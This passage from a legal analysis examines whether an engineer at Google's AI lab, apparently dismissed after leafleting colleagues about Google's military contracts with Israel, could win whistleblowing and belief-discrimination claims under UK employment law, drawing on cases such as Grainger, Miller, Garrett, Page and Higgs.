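*Jhuti* could help him if a manager who disliked his disclosures told human resources that he had resigned, knowing that he had not. Even if human resources believed the manager and ended his employment in good faith, the tribunal could treat the disclosures as the reason. No report suggests that this happened, and he would need messages between managers to prove it.

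The exception is also less useful for his claim about earlier treatment. In *William v Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust* (2024), the EAT held that a detriment claim depends on the motives of the person who imposed the detriment, and that a tribunal cannot attribute another person's motives to them.

The date of the decision could matter as much as who made it. In *Khan v Novai*, an employment tribunal said that Khan's employer had decided to dismiss him before he made his alleged disclosures, so the disclosures could not have been the reason. The Employment Appeal Tribunal allowed his appeal in early 2026, partly because it doubted that timing, according to Employment Cases Update's *Khan v (1) Novai Limited (2) Rawlingson [2026] EAT 19* (2026).

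If Google decided to remove the engineer after the first flyers, anything he disclosed later to human resources cannot have been the reason. If it decided only after the last flyers, his earlier disclosures could still have been part of the reason, but he would have to explain why Google had tolerated them until then. Draft letters, calendar entries and messages to human resources would probably show when managers first discussed his leaving and what reason they gave.

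## Is the belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes protected?

The belief is probably protected, and Google may not dispute that. Few people would call it unworthy of respect. But the belief is not specifically about Google or Israel, and the engineer's flyers were about Google's work for Israel's forces. A tribunal can accept a general belief more easily than a specific one, but relying on a general belief may make it harder for him to show that the flyers expressed it.

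### Section 10 and the Grainger criteria

Section 10 of the Equality Act 2010 covers "any religious or philosophical belief", and also the lack of one. It does not define "philosophical", so tribunals rely on five criteria from *Grainger v Nicholson*, which the EAT decided in November 2009. Tim Nicholson claimed that Grainger, a property company, had dismissed him because of his views on climate change. The company said he was redundant. Mr Justice Burton held that Nicholson's views could qualify if he genuinely held them. A philosophical belief must:

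1. be genuinely held;
2. be a belief, and not just an opinion that depends on what is known at the time;
3. concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour;
4. reach a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance;
5. be worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity, and not in conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

A belief must meet all five criteria, but appeal courts have repeatedly told tribunals to treat them as modest requirements. Tribunals also read section 10 in line with Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion.

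### The Miller case

The closest recent authority is the Employment Appeal Tribunal's decision in *University of Bristol v Dr David Miller* (2026). Miller was a professor of political sociology whose research covered propaganda, lobbying and the Zionist movement. In February 2021 he told a public meeting that the aim was "to end Zionism as a functioning ideology". He also told a student journalist that Bristol's Jewish Society operated under an Israel lobby group. The university dismissed him that October for gross misconduct.

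He relied on the belief that political Zionism is "inherently racist, imperialistic and colonial" and should therefore be opposed. He defined political Zionism as the ideology that a state for Jewish people should exist in the territory of the former British Mandate of Palestine. In 2024 an employment tribunal held that the law protected this belief and that his dismissal was discriminatory. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld both findings on 4 August 2026.

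The EAT said, "Whether the claimant's beliefs are right or wrong is not the issue," and did not rule that Zionism is racist. The first tribunal had accepted that many people would find Miller's views offensive (Irwin Mitchell, *Anti-Zionist beliefs are protected under the Equality Act 2010*). The Community Security Trust, a charity that works to protect British Jews, called the appeal ruling "utterly surreal" (Prinsley, 2026, *Ruling that David Miller was wrongfully dismissed by University of Bristol*).

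In the same way, a tribunal could protect the engineer's belief without deciding whether Google is complicit in anything.

### Does he hold it, and how much of his life must it govern?

Google could ask why someone who thinks no one should be complicit in war crimes was still working there four years after it signed the Nimbus contract. He asked his colleagues much the same question in his flyer. He could answer that he stayed to change the company and risked his job to do so. If Google argues that he resigned over the contract, it will struggle to argue that his objection to the contract was insincere.

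The engineer should still expect questions about his sincerity. In the judgment reproduced in Crealectics' *The Need to Mitigate Climate Change* (2021), Burton thought cross-examination was likely when a claimant relied on a philosophical belief. Nicholson, the claimant in that case, had given evidence that he no longer flew, had renovated his home to save energy, ate less meat and composted his food waste.

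The engineer doesn't need to show that the belief affects every part of their life. In *Gray v Mulberry* (2018), a fashion company's employee refused to sign a copyright agreement because she believed in a creator's right to own her work. She lost, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT) said that requiring a belief to affect all or many aspects of someone's life would set the bar too high. It is enough that the belief affects "a single but important aspect". The University of Bristol argued that anti-Zionism was not a "touchstone" in Miller's life. The EAT rejected this because the first tribunal had found that the belief had played a significant part in his life for many years, including in his teaching and writing.

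Work is clearly an important aspect of life. The engineer's evidence would be stronger if he could show that he acted on the belief before 2025, for instance by turning down jobs or joining campaigns. None of the reports says whether he did.

### Is it only an opinion about the evidence?

The second criterion comes from *McClintock v Department of Constitutional Affairs*, a 2007 EAT decision. McClintock, a magistrate, did not want to hear cases in which he might have to place children with same-sex couples. He had no objection in principle, but he thought there was too little research on how the children fared and accepted that more research might change his mind. The EAT held that this was an opinion and not a belief.

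Google could argue that the engineer's view is of the same kind. He thinks Google is complicit because of what he has read about Nimbus and Gaza, and he might change his mind if Google opened its records. That is a good argument against protecting the belief that Google is complicit in war crimes. But he reportedly relies on the belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes, and an audit of Google's contracts couldn't show that such complicity is acceptable.

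For the belief claim he has to show a settled conviction, while for the whistleblowing claim he has to show that he looked at the facts and drew a reasonable conclusion. Appearing open to correction therefore helps the whistleblowing claim. He can meet both requirements by arguing that he was certain that complicity is wrong and had reasonable grounds for thinking that Google was complicit. If he tells the tribunal that nothing could ever have changed his mind about Google, he may damage the whistleblowing claim without helping the belief claim.

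Research can support a belief without turning it into an opinion. The University of Bristol argued that Miller's views came from his scholarship and so had to be open to revision. The Employment Appeal Tribunal relied on the finding that his research had "helped to reinforce" deeply held convictions that were not open to change. It added that a belief can be protected even if it might change over a lifetime.

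*Anti-Zionism as 'Protected Belief'* (Bolton, 2025) reports two scholars' criticisms of the distinction. Gwyneth Pitt called the result in *McClintock* "breathtaking", because a sincere belief based on nothing could qualify while an opinion based on logic and information could not. Keith Patten argues that the test favours absolutists over people with nuanced views, and that it fits badly with *Grainger*, since any scientific conclusion depends on the present state of the evidence.

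These are fair criticisms, but they matter less for a purely moral belief. Bolton also describes a reading by Naomi Waltham-Smith and James Murray, under which a view based on science needs some moral imperative to count as a belief. The engineer's belief is almost entirely a moral imperative.

### Is it too general?

The belief should easily meet the third criterion, since war crimes are plainly a weighty subject. Google could more easily contest the fourth, by arguing that nearly everyone opposes complicity in war crimes, so the belief is a platitude that doesn't distinguish him from anyone else. In *Mackereth v DWP* (2022), the EAT said that a protected belief must be capable of being understood as a characteristic of the individual.

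But a widely held belief can still be protected, or the Act would not cover the major religions. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Scottish Federation of Housing Associations v Polly Jones* upheld a finding that a belief in participatory democracy met the Grainger test, and that belief is about as general as a political conviction can be. *Mackereth* also helps him, because it warns that the more narrowly someone defines a belief, the less likely it is to count as philosophical.

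Google has a better argument against the word "complicit". People who agree that war crimes are wrong disagree about who shares the blame. Some might blame only a company that supplies a targeting system, while others might also blame one that stores a ministry's payroll, or an engineer whose employer later sells his model to an army. If the claimant can't say roughly where he draws the line, Google could argue that his belief lacks cogency.

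The engineer doesn't need a complete theory behind his belief. Lord Nicholls said in *Williamson*, a 2005 House of Lords case, that a belief must be intelligible but that "too much should not be demanded". In Miller's case, the University of Bristol complained that he had not made clear which form of Zionism he opposed, or why it was inherently racist. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the wording in the list of issues was clear and that his reasons for calling Zionism racist were coherent.

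### Is it just politics?

When ministers introduced protection for beliefs in 2003, they did not intend it to cover political opinion. Bolton quotes their assurance that support for a political party would not qualify. The courts have since interpreted the protection more broadly, and Burton suggested in *Grainger* that socialism, Marxism and free-market capitalism might be protected.

Bristol argued in its written appeal that political beliefs fall outside section 10, but its barrister conceded at the hearing that they could qualify. The Employment Appeal Tribunal agreed, and saw no good reason to exclude Miller's belief just because people might call the issue political. It also noted that a belief can be about a single cause. After this ruling, Google would struggle to argue that a belief about war crimes is too political, since it is further from party politics than Miller's was.

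Google could cite *Fairbanks v Change Grow Live*, in which an employment tribunal refused to protect support for Brexit. One of its reasons was that otherwise more than half the electorate would hold a protected belief, according to Ward Hadaway's *Supporting Brexit is not a philosophical belief*. That reason is weak, because the number of people who share a belief doesn't show whether it is philosophical. The tribunal's better reason, reported by the Free Speech Union, was that it found it "difficult to see the underlying philosophical belief" behind the claimant's opinions. People wanted to leave the European Union for many different reasons, whereas the engineer's belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes is itself the underlying principle.

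The argument also carries a risk for Google. Ward Hadaway points out that the two-year service requirement for ordinary unfair dismissal doesn't apply to people dismissed for their political opinions. If the engineer had worked there for less than two years, arguing that his views are political might defeat his belief claim but give him an unfair dismissal claim he wouldn't otherwise have.

Bolton has a deeper objection to protecting political views as beliefs. He argues that the law pushed Miller into presenting anti-Zionism as a conviction that came before his research and that no evidence could change. Bolton says this makes anti-Zionism harder to distinguish from antisemitism and makes the research look less like scholarship. He was writing about the 2024 ruling, before the appeal. The EAT did not have to address his argument, because the university had accepted that it did not dismiss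 Miller for antisemitism.

Bolton's point is a weak objection to a fixed conviction that complicity in war crimes is wrong. It would be much stronger if the engineer claimed a fixed conviction that Israel's army commits war crimes, because he would then have to tell the tribunal that no evidence about the army's conduct could change his mind. That would make him look prejudiced.

### Is it worthy of respect?

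The fifth criterion, that a belief must be worthy of respect in a democratic society, excludes very few beliefs. Maya Forstater, a researcher at a think tank, believed that sex is biological and cannot change. An employment tribunal held that her belief failed this criterion, but the EAT reversed that decision in *Forstater v CGD Europe* (2021). The EAT said the criterion should exclude only beliefs comparable to Nazism or totalitarianism, or beliefs that espouse violence and hatred in their gravest forms. Beliefs that offend, shock or disturb other people can still qualify, although an employer may sometimes restrict how workers express them.

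A belief that people should not help to commit war crimes is nowhere near that line. English law makes it a crime to give such help intentionally.

A claimant can still fail if his belief includes views more objectionable than its label suggests. Thomas, who worked for an NHS trust, relied on a belief in English nationalism. The tribunal accepted that he held the belief sincerely and that it concerned a substantial aspect of human life, but his nationalism included anti-Islamic views. According to Thompsons, the EAT agreed that these views put the belief outside the law's protection.

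Bristol made a similar argument on appeal, that Miller's "true" beliefs included support for violence against Zionists. The Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT) refused to consider this because the university's barrister had told the first tribunal that he did not dispute Miller's account of his belief. The tribunal had also accepted Miller's evidence that he did not support violence. For the same reasons, the EAT saw no error in the tribunal's refusal to admit three of his tweets from November 2023, which the university produced on the last day of evidence.

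Bolton thinks the university harmed its case by accepting such a minimal version of what Miller believed. Google could ask the engineer early on for a full account of his views about Israel. But this would gain it little on the fifth criterion, since even Miller's belief passed. A fuller account might help the engineer by bringing the belief closer to what he wrote on the flyers.

### Pacifism, veganism and the Palestinian flag

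No published ruling appears to address whether opposition to the arms trade is a protected belief. Pacifism is the nearest established example. In *Williamson*, Lord Walker called it an "uncontroversial" case of a belief that Article 9 covers. The engineer's belief is narrower, since he could accept that some wars are lawful, but it rests on a similar moral concern about violence.

In 1978 the European Commission of Human Rights accepted that Article 9 could protect pacifism as a philosophy. In that case, Pat Arrowsmith, a British pacifist, had given soldiers at an army camp leaflets urging them to refuse to serve in Northern Ireland, and a court had convicted her of trying to turn them from their duty. The case is less encouraging for the engineer because the Commission also held that the leaflets did not themselves express pacifism, even if pacifism had motivated her to hand them out.

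Employment tribunals have also considered beliefs about avoiding complicity in harm to animals. Jordi Casamitjana, an ethical vegan, told colleagues at an animal welfare charity that its pension fund invested in companies that tested on animals. The charity dismissed him, and in 2020 an employment tribunal held that ethical veganism was protected. 3PB's *Casamitjana v The League Against Cruel Sports* contrasts this with *Conisbee v Crossley Farms*, where another tribunal held that vegetarianism was not protected, and suggests that a dietary choice is unlikely to be enough even if it has a moral basis. Casamitjana's belief shaped much of his life, not only his diet. The two rulings don't bind other tribunals, but they suggest that the engineer should give evidence of how his belief affects what he does.

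A recent case about a Palestinian flag badge doesn't show whether support for Palestinian rights can be a philosophical belief, because the claimant didn't rely on one. Zara Saiyed, a Muslim security officer at Heathrow, complained after a colleague challenged her over the badge in November 2023. She claimed discrimination because of race and religion, but the tribunal found no evidence that either had motivated the airport and dismissed all her claims, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Heathrow worker claims ‘discrimination’ after being asked to take off Palestinian badge* (2026).

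### The gap between the belief and the flyers

*London Ambulance Service NHS Trust v Mr Ricky Garrett*, which the Employment Appeal Tribunal decided in May 2026, is the greatest danger to the engineer's claim. Garrett, an ambulance crew member, said during a conversation at work about Black Lives Matter that he did not agree with the concept of systemic racism. His employer gave him a final written warning for this conversation and an earlier argument with a colleague.

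In his claim form, Garrett said he believed that systemic racism does not exist. The trust disputed that this was a protected belief. By the time of a preliminary hearing in 2023, he was relying on a different belief, that people should treat everyone with respect and as one race, which the trust accepted was protected. A majority of the tribunal decided that his remarks about systemic racism manifested this second belief, meaning they were closely and directly connected to it, and awarded him £3,750.

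Judge Auerbach overturned the decision. The belief Garrett relied on was about how people ought to behave, while his remarks were about what society is like. Someone could believe in treating everyone equally and also think that systemic racism exists. Garrett lost because the belief he had adopted, which nobody disputed, was not the one he had expressed.

The engineer could lose in the same way. The belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes is about what people ought to do, whereas the flyers made a claim about what Google does, that it "provides military AI to forces committing genocide". A Google executive could sincerely share that belief and think the flyers were false. Google could therefore accept that the belief is protected and argue only that the flyers did not express it.

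But the engineer's position is better than Garrett's in one respect, because he was applying his principle to his employer, whereas Garrett's view of society did not follow from his belief in equal respect. Under *Mackereth*, an opinion can manifest a belief, so the flyers may qualify even though they depend on disputed facts. He still has to show that they were "intimately linked" to the belief, the test the European Court of Human Rights set in *Eweida v United Kingdom* (2013). Showing that the belief inspired him to write them is not enough.

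His best evidence may be the flyer's other line, "Is your paycheck worth this?", which prompts colleagues to consider whether they share responsibility for what their employer does. That is very close to saying that no one should be complicit, although the line does little for his whistleblowing claim. He would want the tribunal to read the two lines together. Google might add that the flyer refers to genocide while the belief is about war crimes, but a tribunal is unlikely to expect that much precision.

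The wording of the belief could settle the point. Nicholson's barrister described his belief in two parts: that mankind is heading towards catastrophic climate change, and that everyone therefore has a moral duty to help avoid it "and to persuade others to do the same". Miller's belief also combined a claim about the world with a duty to act on it, and his comments in 2021 repeated that belief almost word for word. The engineer's belief, as reported, contains only the moral principle. The table compares it with some alternatives.

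| Possible wording | Would a tribunal protect it? | Did the flyers express it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No one should be complicit in war crimes (as reported) | Very likely | Open to argument after *Garrett* |
| No one should be complicit in war crimes, and people have a duty to warn others who may be | Likely; it resembles Nicholson's duty to persuade others | Probably |
| Technology companies should not supply armies that commit war crimes | Likely | Probably, though Google could deny that it does so |
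| Google is complicit in genocide in Gaza and should stop | Doubtful; it looks like an opinion on current evidence | Yes |

The second version seems best for him, provided it is true. He would have to show that he thought he had a duty to warn people when he handed out the flyers. Handing out more flyers after the meetings with human resources would be some evidence of that.

A more directly worded belief can be protected. Seery (2026), in *London Ambulance Service NHS Trust v Garrett*, contrasts Garrett's case with *Corby v Acas*, where an employment tribunal held that opposition to critical race theory was itself a protected belief. If Garrett had kept his original wording, it would have been harder to argue that the law protected his belief, but he could easily have shown that he had expressed it.

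The wording in the press comes from Foxglove's summary, and the claim form may contain a fuller statement of the belief. If it doesn't, the engineer's lawyers should try to finalise one before the list of issues is settled. After that, they would probably need the tribunal's permission to change the wording, and Google could argue that he had rewritten his belief to fit the flyers.

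## Was he punished for the belief or for how he expressed it?

Once the tribunal has settled what the engineer believes, the belief claim depends mainly on what Google objected to. If managers acted because he said that people should not be complicit in war crimes, they discriminated against him and Google cannot justify it. If they objected only to how he said it, for instance by leafleting the office, Google can still win, but it must show that its response was proportionate, which would be hard if it dismissed him.

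The belief claim has one clear advantage over the whistleblowing dismissal claim. Under the Equality Act, his belief needs only to have materially influenced the decision, whereas whistleblowing must have been the main reason for his dismissal.

The tribunal would have to answer four questions:

1. Were his words closely and directly connected to the belief?
2. Did the belief, or his expression of it, materially influence Google's decision?
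3. Did Google object to something about the way he expressed it?
4. If so, was Google's response proportionate?

### Expressing a belief or making an accusation

Garrett lost his case because his remarks about systemic racism did not express the belief he relied on. Google could also cite the *Miller* ruling, because some of what Miller said fell outside his stated belief too.

The University of Bristol dismissed Miller for his remarks about Zionism and about Jewish students. He had condemned Zionism, attacked Jewish student groups, and told the Jewish Chronicle that a "violent, racist foreign regime" was using Jewish students as "political pawns". His stated belief did not mention students, so the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that his remarks about students did not express it, even though he made them alongside his remarks about Zionism. It agreed with the first tribunal that he could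 have explained his views on Zionism without mentioning students.

Google could make the same point about the flyers. The engineer's belief, as reported, does not mention Google, and he could have told colleagues that no one should be complicit in war crimes without accusing their employer of anything. If the tribunal agreed, the accusation would not count as an expression of the belief, and the Equality Act would not require Google to justify acting on it. The engineer could still rely on his other claims.

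The comparison with the students is not very close, though. Someone can oppose Zionism without having a view on student societies, whereas complicity always means a particular person is helping with a particular wrong. If the engineer believes that no one should be complicit in war crimes, and thinks that his employer is, he can hardly express that belief at work without saying so. Miller's case also offers the engineer some support. Professor Norman, the dean who dismissed Miller, accepted that a passage calling Israel a "settler colonial society" expressed Miller's beliefs, although the belief Miller relied on was about an ideology.

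A case against Lloyds Bank is less encouraging for the engineer. Two employees, Sohail and Khalid, brought claims after the bank disciplined them over their posts. The claims failed. According to the European Legal Support Center, which supported them, the tribunal found that the posts did not sufficiently express their religious beliefs. The engineer relies on a moral belief that is directly about the conduct he was criticising, so he should find it easier to show a connection between his belief and what he wrote. But he would still have to show that connection for the particular flyers and emails that Google acted on.

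The emails support his belief claim less clearly than the flyers do. An email criticising the change to Google's AI principles could express his belief if he warned that the company's technology might now help an army commit war crimes. If he argued only that Google had broken a promise to its staff, the connection to his belief is weaker. His suggestion that colleagues should unionise does not express the belief at all, so the belief claim would fail if Google objected only to that.

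### Did the belief influence the decision?

Section 13 of the Equality Act forbids an employer to treat a worker less favourably than it treats or would treat others "because of" a protected characteristic. The belief does not have to be the only or main reason for the treatment, but it must have had a significant or material influence. The tribunal examines the decision-maker's thinking, and the influence can be subconscious. A manager who sincerely thought he was enforcing a policy might still have acted partly because he disliked the message.

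Managers rarely admit to punishing someone for a belief, so section 136 of the Equality Act 2010 makes discrimination easier to prove. If the engineer proves facts from which the tribunal could infer discrimination, Google has to prove that it did not discriminate. He must still prove that Google dismissed him or treated him badly in some other way.

Norman's evidence in *Miller* shows how a tribunal finds the real reason. She said she objected to the manner of Miller's comments and to his singling out students. But she accepted that it would not have been gross misconduct if he had linked the student groups to a pro-Zionist cause. The university had also taken no action in October 2020, when he made similar comments about students to a student newspaper without attacking Zionism in the same terms. When his lawyer asked what she would have decided if he had left out the references to Zionism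 being racist, she replied, "that did not happen." The tribunal concluded that his belief had materially influenced her.

Google's managers would probably face similar questions, such as whether they would have acted against an engineer who handed out flyers praising Google's work for Israel.

Google's assurance to Computer Weekly that it does not dismiss people for opinions or constructive debate within its policies is weak evidence of what particular managers thought in autumn 2025. The word "constructive" could also cause Google trouble, because Norman's dismissal letter criticised Miller for not seeking "constructive dialogue and debate" and for leaving out the opposing view. If a manager thought the flyers were unconstructive because they gave only one side, he was arguably objecting to the engineer having a firm belief and stating it.

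The low threshold would also help the engineer if Google says it honestly thought he had resigned. He would only need to show that dislike of what he had been saying about Gaza materially influenced managers when they treated an ambiguous message as a resignation.

He also has to identify the person who had the discriminatory motive. In *CLFIS v Reynolds* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that a decision is not discriminatory just because an innocent decision-maker relied on information from someone with a discriminatory motive. If a hostile manager gave human resources a misleading report about the flyers, the engineer would need to complain about that report as a separate act of discrimination.

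### When an employer can object to the manner

Employers usually cannot justify direct discrimination, except on grounds of age. For example, a sensible business reason is no defence for dismissing someone because of her race. The courts treat beliefs differently because people may express them in ways that harm others. The Court of Appeal set out the rules in two cases that Christians brought after losing their posts.

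The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Page v NHS Trust Development Authority* (2021) concerned Richard Page, a non-executive director of an NHS mental health trust in Kent. Page was also a magistrate, and believed that a child should always have a mother and a father. After he received a reprimand over an adoption by a same-sex couple, he talked to the press about it. In January 2015 the trust's chair told him to warn the trust of any further media coverage. That March he appeared on BBC Breakfast without warning it, the same day he wrote to apologise for the earlier trouble. A year later he said on Good Morning Britain that homosexual activity was wrong.

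An NHS body suspended him and eventually decided that he should not serve as a director. It worried that patients and staff would lose confidence in him, and noted that he had ignored the request for notice. He lost his discrimination claim at every stage. The Court of Appeal held that the body acted because he had voiced his views in the media, not because he held them, as XpertHR explains.

According to Lord Justice Underhill, an employer discriminates if it acts because a worker holds or expresses a protected belief, but not if it acts because he expressed it in a way "to which objection could justifiably be taken" and its response is justified. If the response isn't justified, the tribunal treats the employer as having objected to the belief itself. In *Higgs*, Underhill added that the "way" someone expresses a belief includes the circumstances in which he does it, which would cover handing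 out flyers in an office.

Google might argue that the engineer, like Page, carried on after his employer had spoken to him. But Page was a senior figure speaking on national television, and the trust had made the fairly modest request that he tell it first. The trust also asked him to promise not to express his views in public, and he refused. When human resources reportedly discouraged the engineer's actions, it was closer to asking for that promise than to asking for notice.

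The Court of Appeal's *Kristie Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025) is more favourable to employees. Higgs was a pastoral administrator at a secondary school in Gloucestershire. In October 2018 she shared Facebook posts opposing what schools taught about same-sex marriage and gender. She introduced one by claiming, in capitals, that "they are brainwashing our children". A parent complained, and the school dismissed her for gross misconduct.

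The school argued that the posts were grossly insulting and could damage its reputation. They did contain slurs such as "far-left zealots", according to Irwin Mitchell's *Conflicts of belief in the workplace*, and the court was prepared to accept that the school could object to them. But it held that dismissing Higgs was "unquestionably a disproportionate response", as International Employment Lawyer reports. She had worked there for six years without complaint, and there was no reason to think that she had expressed these views at work or would treat gay or trans pupils differently. Few people could see her account, and the posts were provocative but did not express hatred.

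According to Underhill's conclusions in Employment Cases Update's *Higgs v Farmor's School [2025] EWCA Civ 109*, an employer discriminates if it dismisses someone merely for expressing a protected belief that it dislikes. It also discriminates if it does so to protect its reputation with a third party who objects to the belief. If the employer objects to how the person expressed the belief, it must show that dismissal was a proportionate response.

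If a manager worried that Israel's government or another customer would hear about the flyers and take offence at the accusation, the rule about third parties would prevent Google from justifying the engineer's dismissal on that ground. There is no public evidence that any customer complained.

The engineer cannot sue Google for breaching the European Convention on Human Rights because Google is a private company. But British courts have to interpret the Equality Act consistently with the Convention where they can, so the Convention's protection for belief and free speech still helps him indirectly. According to *Higgs*, that protection is particularly important for speech on matters of public and political interest, which include a company's work for an army at war.

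### If Google objected to the message

The best evidence that he was punished for the belief may be the meetings with human resources. If Google discouraged "any communication" linking it to the war in Gaza, as Foxglove suggests, the restriction would have covered even a polite email to one colleague, so it had nothing to do with tone or leaflets.

If that was the instruction, and Google dismissed him for ignoring it, the tribunal could easily find that Google objected to his message. If that message expressed his belief, he would win without any argument about proportionality. But notes showing that human resources only asked him to stop leaving paper on desks would badly weaken this part of his case.

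Google could argue that it objected to the accusation because it was false. That might not help, because the law protects people whose beliefs are wrong. An employer might still reasonably object if an employee makes a very serious accusation without checking it, or repeats it after learning that it is untrue. The tribunal could treat that as an objection to how the employee expressed the belief. The engineer's research before writing the flyers would then matter to both the belief claim and the whistleblowing claim.

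### If Google enforced a neutral rule on leafleting

If Google had a written rule against unauthorised flyers and had enforced it against people promoting other causes, the engineer would struggle to show that it treated him worse than it would have treated anyone else. If his belief did not influence the decision, Google did not directly discriminate against him.

He could reply that he was expressing his belief through the flyers, so under *Page* and *Higgs* Google still has to justify what it did to him. If the tribunal accepted this, it could find that the rule was reasonable but that dismissing him for breaking it was not. A ban on leafleting is easy to defend because it leaves people free to express the same belief by other means, whereas dismissal is much more severe.

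A neutral rule can also be indirect discrimination if it puts people who share a belief at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. No report mentions such a claim, and the engineer would probably struggle to show that a leafleting ban disadvantaged people who oppose complicity in war crimes more than people promoting other causes.

Zara Saiyed's case against Heathrow supports the idea that an employer can control political messages at work without discriminating. The dispute began with her Palestinian flag badge, but her claims were about what followed, including the airport's moderation of meetings and internal communications and its enforcement of badge and uniform policies, according to Cloisters' *Tribunal dismiss claims which arose following a dispute*. She compared a demand to remove the flag to a demand to remove her hijab. After nearly two weeks of evidence,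 the tribunal concluded that the airport's decisions were management responses to an increasingly complex dispute, The Jewish Chronicle reports. The tribunal also found that Saiyed sometimes sincerely believed things that documents from the time showed to be wrong.

Google should not rely too heavily on the case. A uniform policy is an obvious reason to restrict badges, and Saiyed worked with passengers, whereas the engineer worked in an office with other engineers. But the case does suggest that the engineer will need documents showing why his managers acted, and that his sincere impression of their motives may count for little.

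### If Google did both

Managers who saw the flyers may well have disliked both the leafleting and the accusation. *Miller* could then be very helpful to the engineer.

The Employment Appeal Tribunal found that the university had dismissed Miller for two reasons that operated together. The first was his remarks about students, which were blameworthy and did not express his stated belief. The second was his statements about Zionism, which did express it. Because those statements were a material part of the reason for the dismissal, it was discriminatory. The university could not defend the dismissal as proportionate, because it had no justifiable objection to the statements about Zionism.

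Dickinson sums this up in *The Miller judgment draws its line through students* as "One bad reason spoils the lot". It could therefore be enough if a manager wrote in an email that the engineer had to go because he was leafleting and because staff should not link Google to Gaza. Google would then have to persuade the tribunal that the objection to his message made no material difference, or that his message did not express the belief.

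Google could answer that *Miller* covers only an objection to the belief, or to an unobjectionable statement of it, and that its managers objected to the flyers as a whole because of where and how the engineer used them. In *Miller*, the University of Bristol objected to remarks on two different subjects, which the tribunal could separate. A flyer's tone and message are harder to separate, because a manager who objects to the tone has also read the message. If it were discrimination whenever the message played any part, an employer could hardly ever use the defence that *Page* and *Higgs* allow.

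That seems a fair reading of *Miller*, but it helps Google only if its managers did not also object when he said the same thing politely. The reported meetings with human resources suggest they may have.

The appeal judges added that, even if they were wrong about this, the first tribunal had been entitled to find the dismissal disproportionate. A warning would have been enough, and the university could have explained more clearly what staff were allowed to say in public about students. Miller lost his argument that the university should not have found him guilty of any misconduct, because the misconduct lay in his remarks about students.

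Bristol also argued that *Higgs* was wrongly decided, but only to preserve the point for a further appeal, since it accepted that the Employment Appeal Tribunal had to follow *Higgs*. Dickinson takes this as a hint that the university was at least considering one. In its August 2026 statement, the university said it was disappointed with the ruling but did not announce an appeal. The Court of Appeal normally follows its own decisions, so Bristol would probably have to reach the Supreme Court to have *Higgs* overruled. Even if it succeeded on that point, it might still lose the case, because the main finding against it did not depend on whether the dismissal was proportionate.

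The engineer could gain or lose if the Supreme Court reconsidered *Higgs*. The court might decide that employers need not justify their response when they object only to how an employee expressed a belief, which would help Google. It might instead decide that employers can never justify direct discrimination over someone's expression of a belief.

### Would dismissing him have been proportionate?

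If the tribunal finds that Google objected only to how he expressed the belief, Google must first identify a rule he broke. The rule can be in his contract or a company policy, but it must be clear enough for him to foresee what might happen if he broke it. Staff must also have access to the policy, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Belief discrimination* (2026).

Google could have a problem if it relies on the rule against "aggressive language" that Sofia Liguori described, because an engineer might not have guessed that the word "genocide" was aggressive when a UN rapporteur had used it about the same war. Google would be much safer relying on a policy that plainly banned flyers.

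The tribunal would then consider whether Google's aim was important enough, whether its response was connected to that aim, and whether a less severe response would have worked. Finally, it would weigh the importance of the aim against the effect on the engineer. The courts have approved nine factors for this exercise, though a tribunal does not have to use all of them in every case. The table compares Higgs's case with what is known about the engineer's.

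| Factor | Higgs | The engineer, on the reported facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Opposition to teaching about gender fluidity and same-sex marriage | An accusation that Google supplies forces committing genocide; criticism of its AI principles |
| Tone | Provocative, with some insults | Accusatory, but with no reported insults to individuals |
| Extent | A few Facebook posts | Flyers on more than one occasion, posters, emails and forum posts; no numbers reported |
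| Expected audience | People who could see her personal account | Colleagues |
| Effect on other people and the business | One parent complained | No reported complaint or disruption |
| Whether people might think the employer agreed | She used her maiden name and did not mention the school | Very unlikely, since he was attacking Google |
| Power over the people affected | She supervised pupils whom teachers had removed from class | None reported |
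| Nature of the business | A secondary school | An AI laboratory, where he was addressing other staff |
| Less severe options | The school dismissed her without notice | A formal warning or a specific ban on leafleting |

He is at least as well placed as Higgs on most of these factors. The main exception is that he expressed his belief at work. The court gave weight to Higgs not having expressed her views at the school, and an employer has more right to control what staff do in its offices than what they post at home. He also repeated his conduct after the meetings with human resources.

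His tone should not be a serious problem for his claim. The line about genocide is harsh, but any accusation of helping a genocide is likely to sound harsh. In *Husain v Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2025), the High Court said that abrasive speech does not lose its protection merely because it may offend people. His position would be much worse if he had written anything abusive about Israelis or Jewish people, but there are no reports that he did.

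Google would have a better argument about the effect on colleagues. Some may have had family in Israel, and others may have resented a flyer that invited them to feel guilty about their pay. Employers have a legitimate interest in protecting staff from harassment, and flyers left on a desk every week are harder to avoid than a Facebook account. Google would need evidence that colleagues were affected, such as complaints from the time, and even a large number of complaints might not be enough. Bristol received a lot of correspondence about Miller, much of it demanding disciplinary action, but its decision to dismiss him was still disproportionate.

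As with the whistleblowing claim, his case on the emails depends more on how many he sent and to whom. It helps him that he kept the argument inside the company, because he risked less damage to his employer's reputation than Page did by going on television. Google's critics had been making similar accusations about Nimbus in public for years.

There is no sign that he stopped anyone from working. In April 2024 Google dismissed 28 members of the group No Tech for Apartheid in the United States. It said that protesters had physically impeded other employees' work and kept them out of its facilities, according to Michigan Public (2024). An employer in Britain would find it much easier to justify dismissing people for obstructing colleagues in this way than for handing out flyers.

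One way for Google to distinguish *Miller* is to argue that DeepMind is not a university. The first tribunal thought an academic institution should be ready to put up with criticism when its academics speak freely about their subjects. A company has no such duty to its engineers. The engineer might answer that Google had encouraged debate about the ethics of AI, and that its spokesperson still says staff may share their opinions.

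Google's biggest difficulty is probably that no formal warning has been reported. Google could have told him in writing which conduct had to stop and what would happen if he carried on. It could also have removed the flyers, limited his access to mailing lists or offered him a meeting with someone responsible for the contract. If it took steps like these and he kept leafleting, dismissal would be easier to defend. Dismissing him after only an informal conversation would look much more like what Bristol did to Miller.

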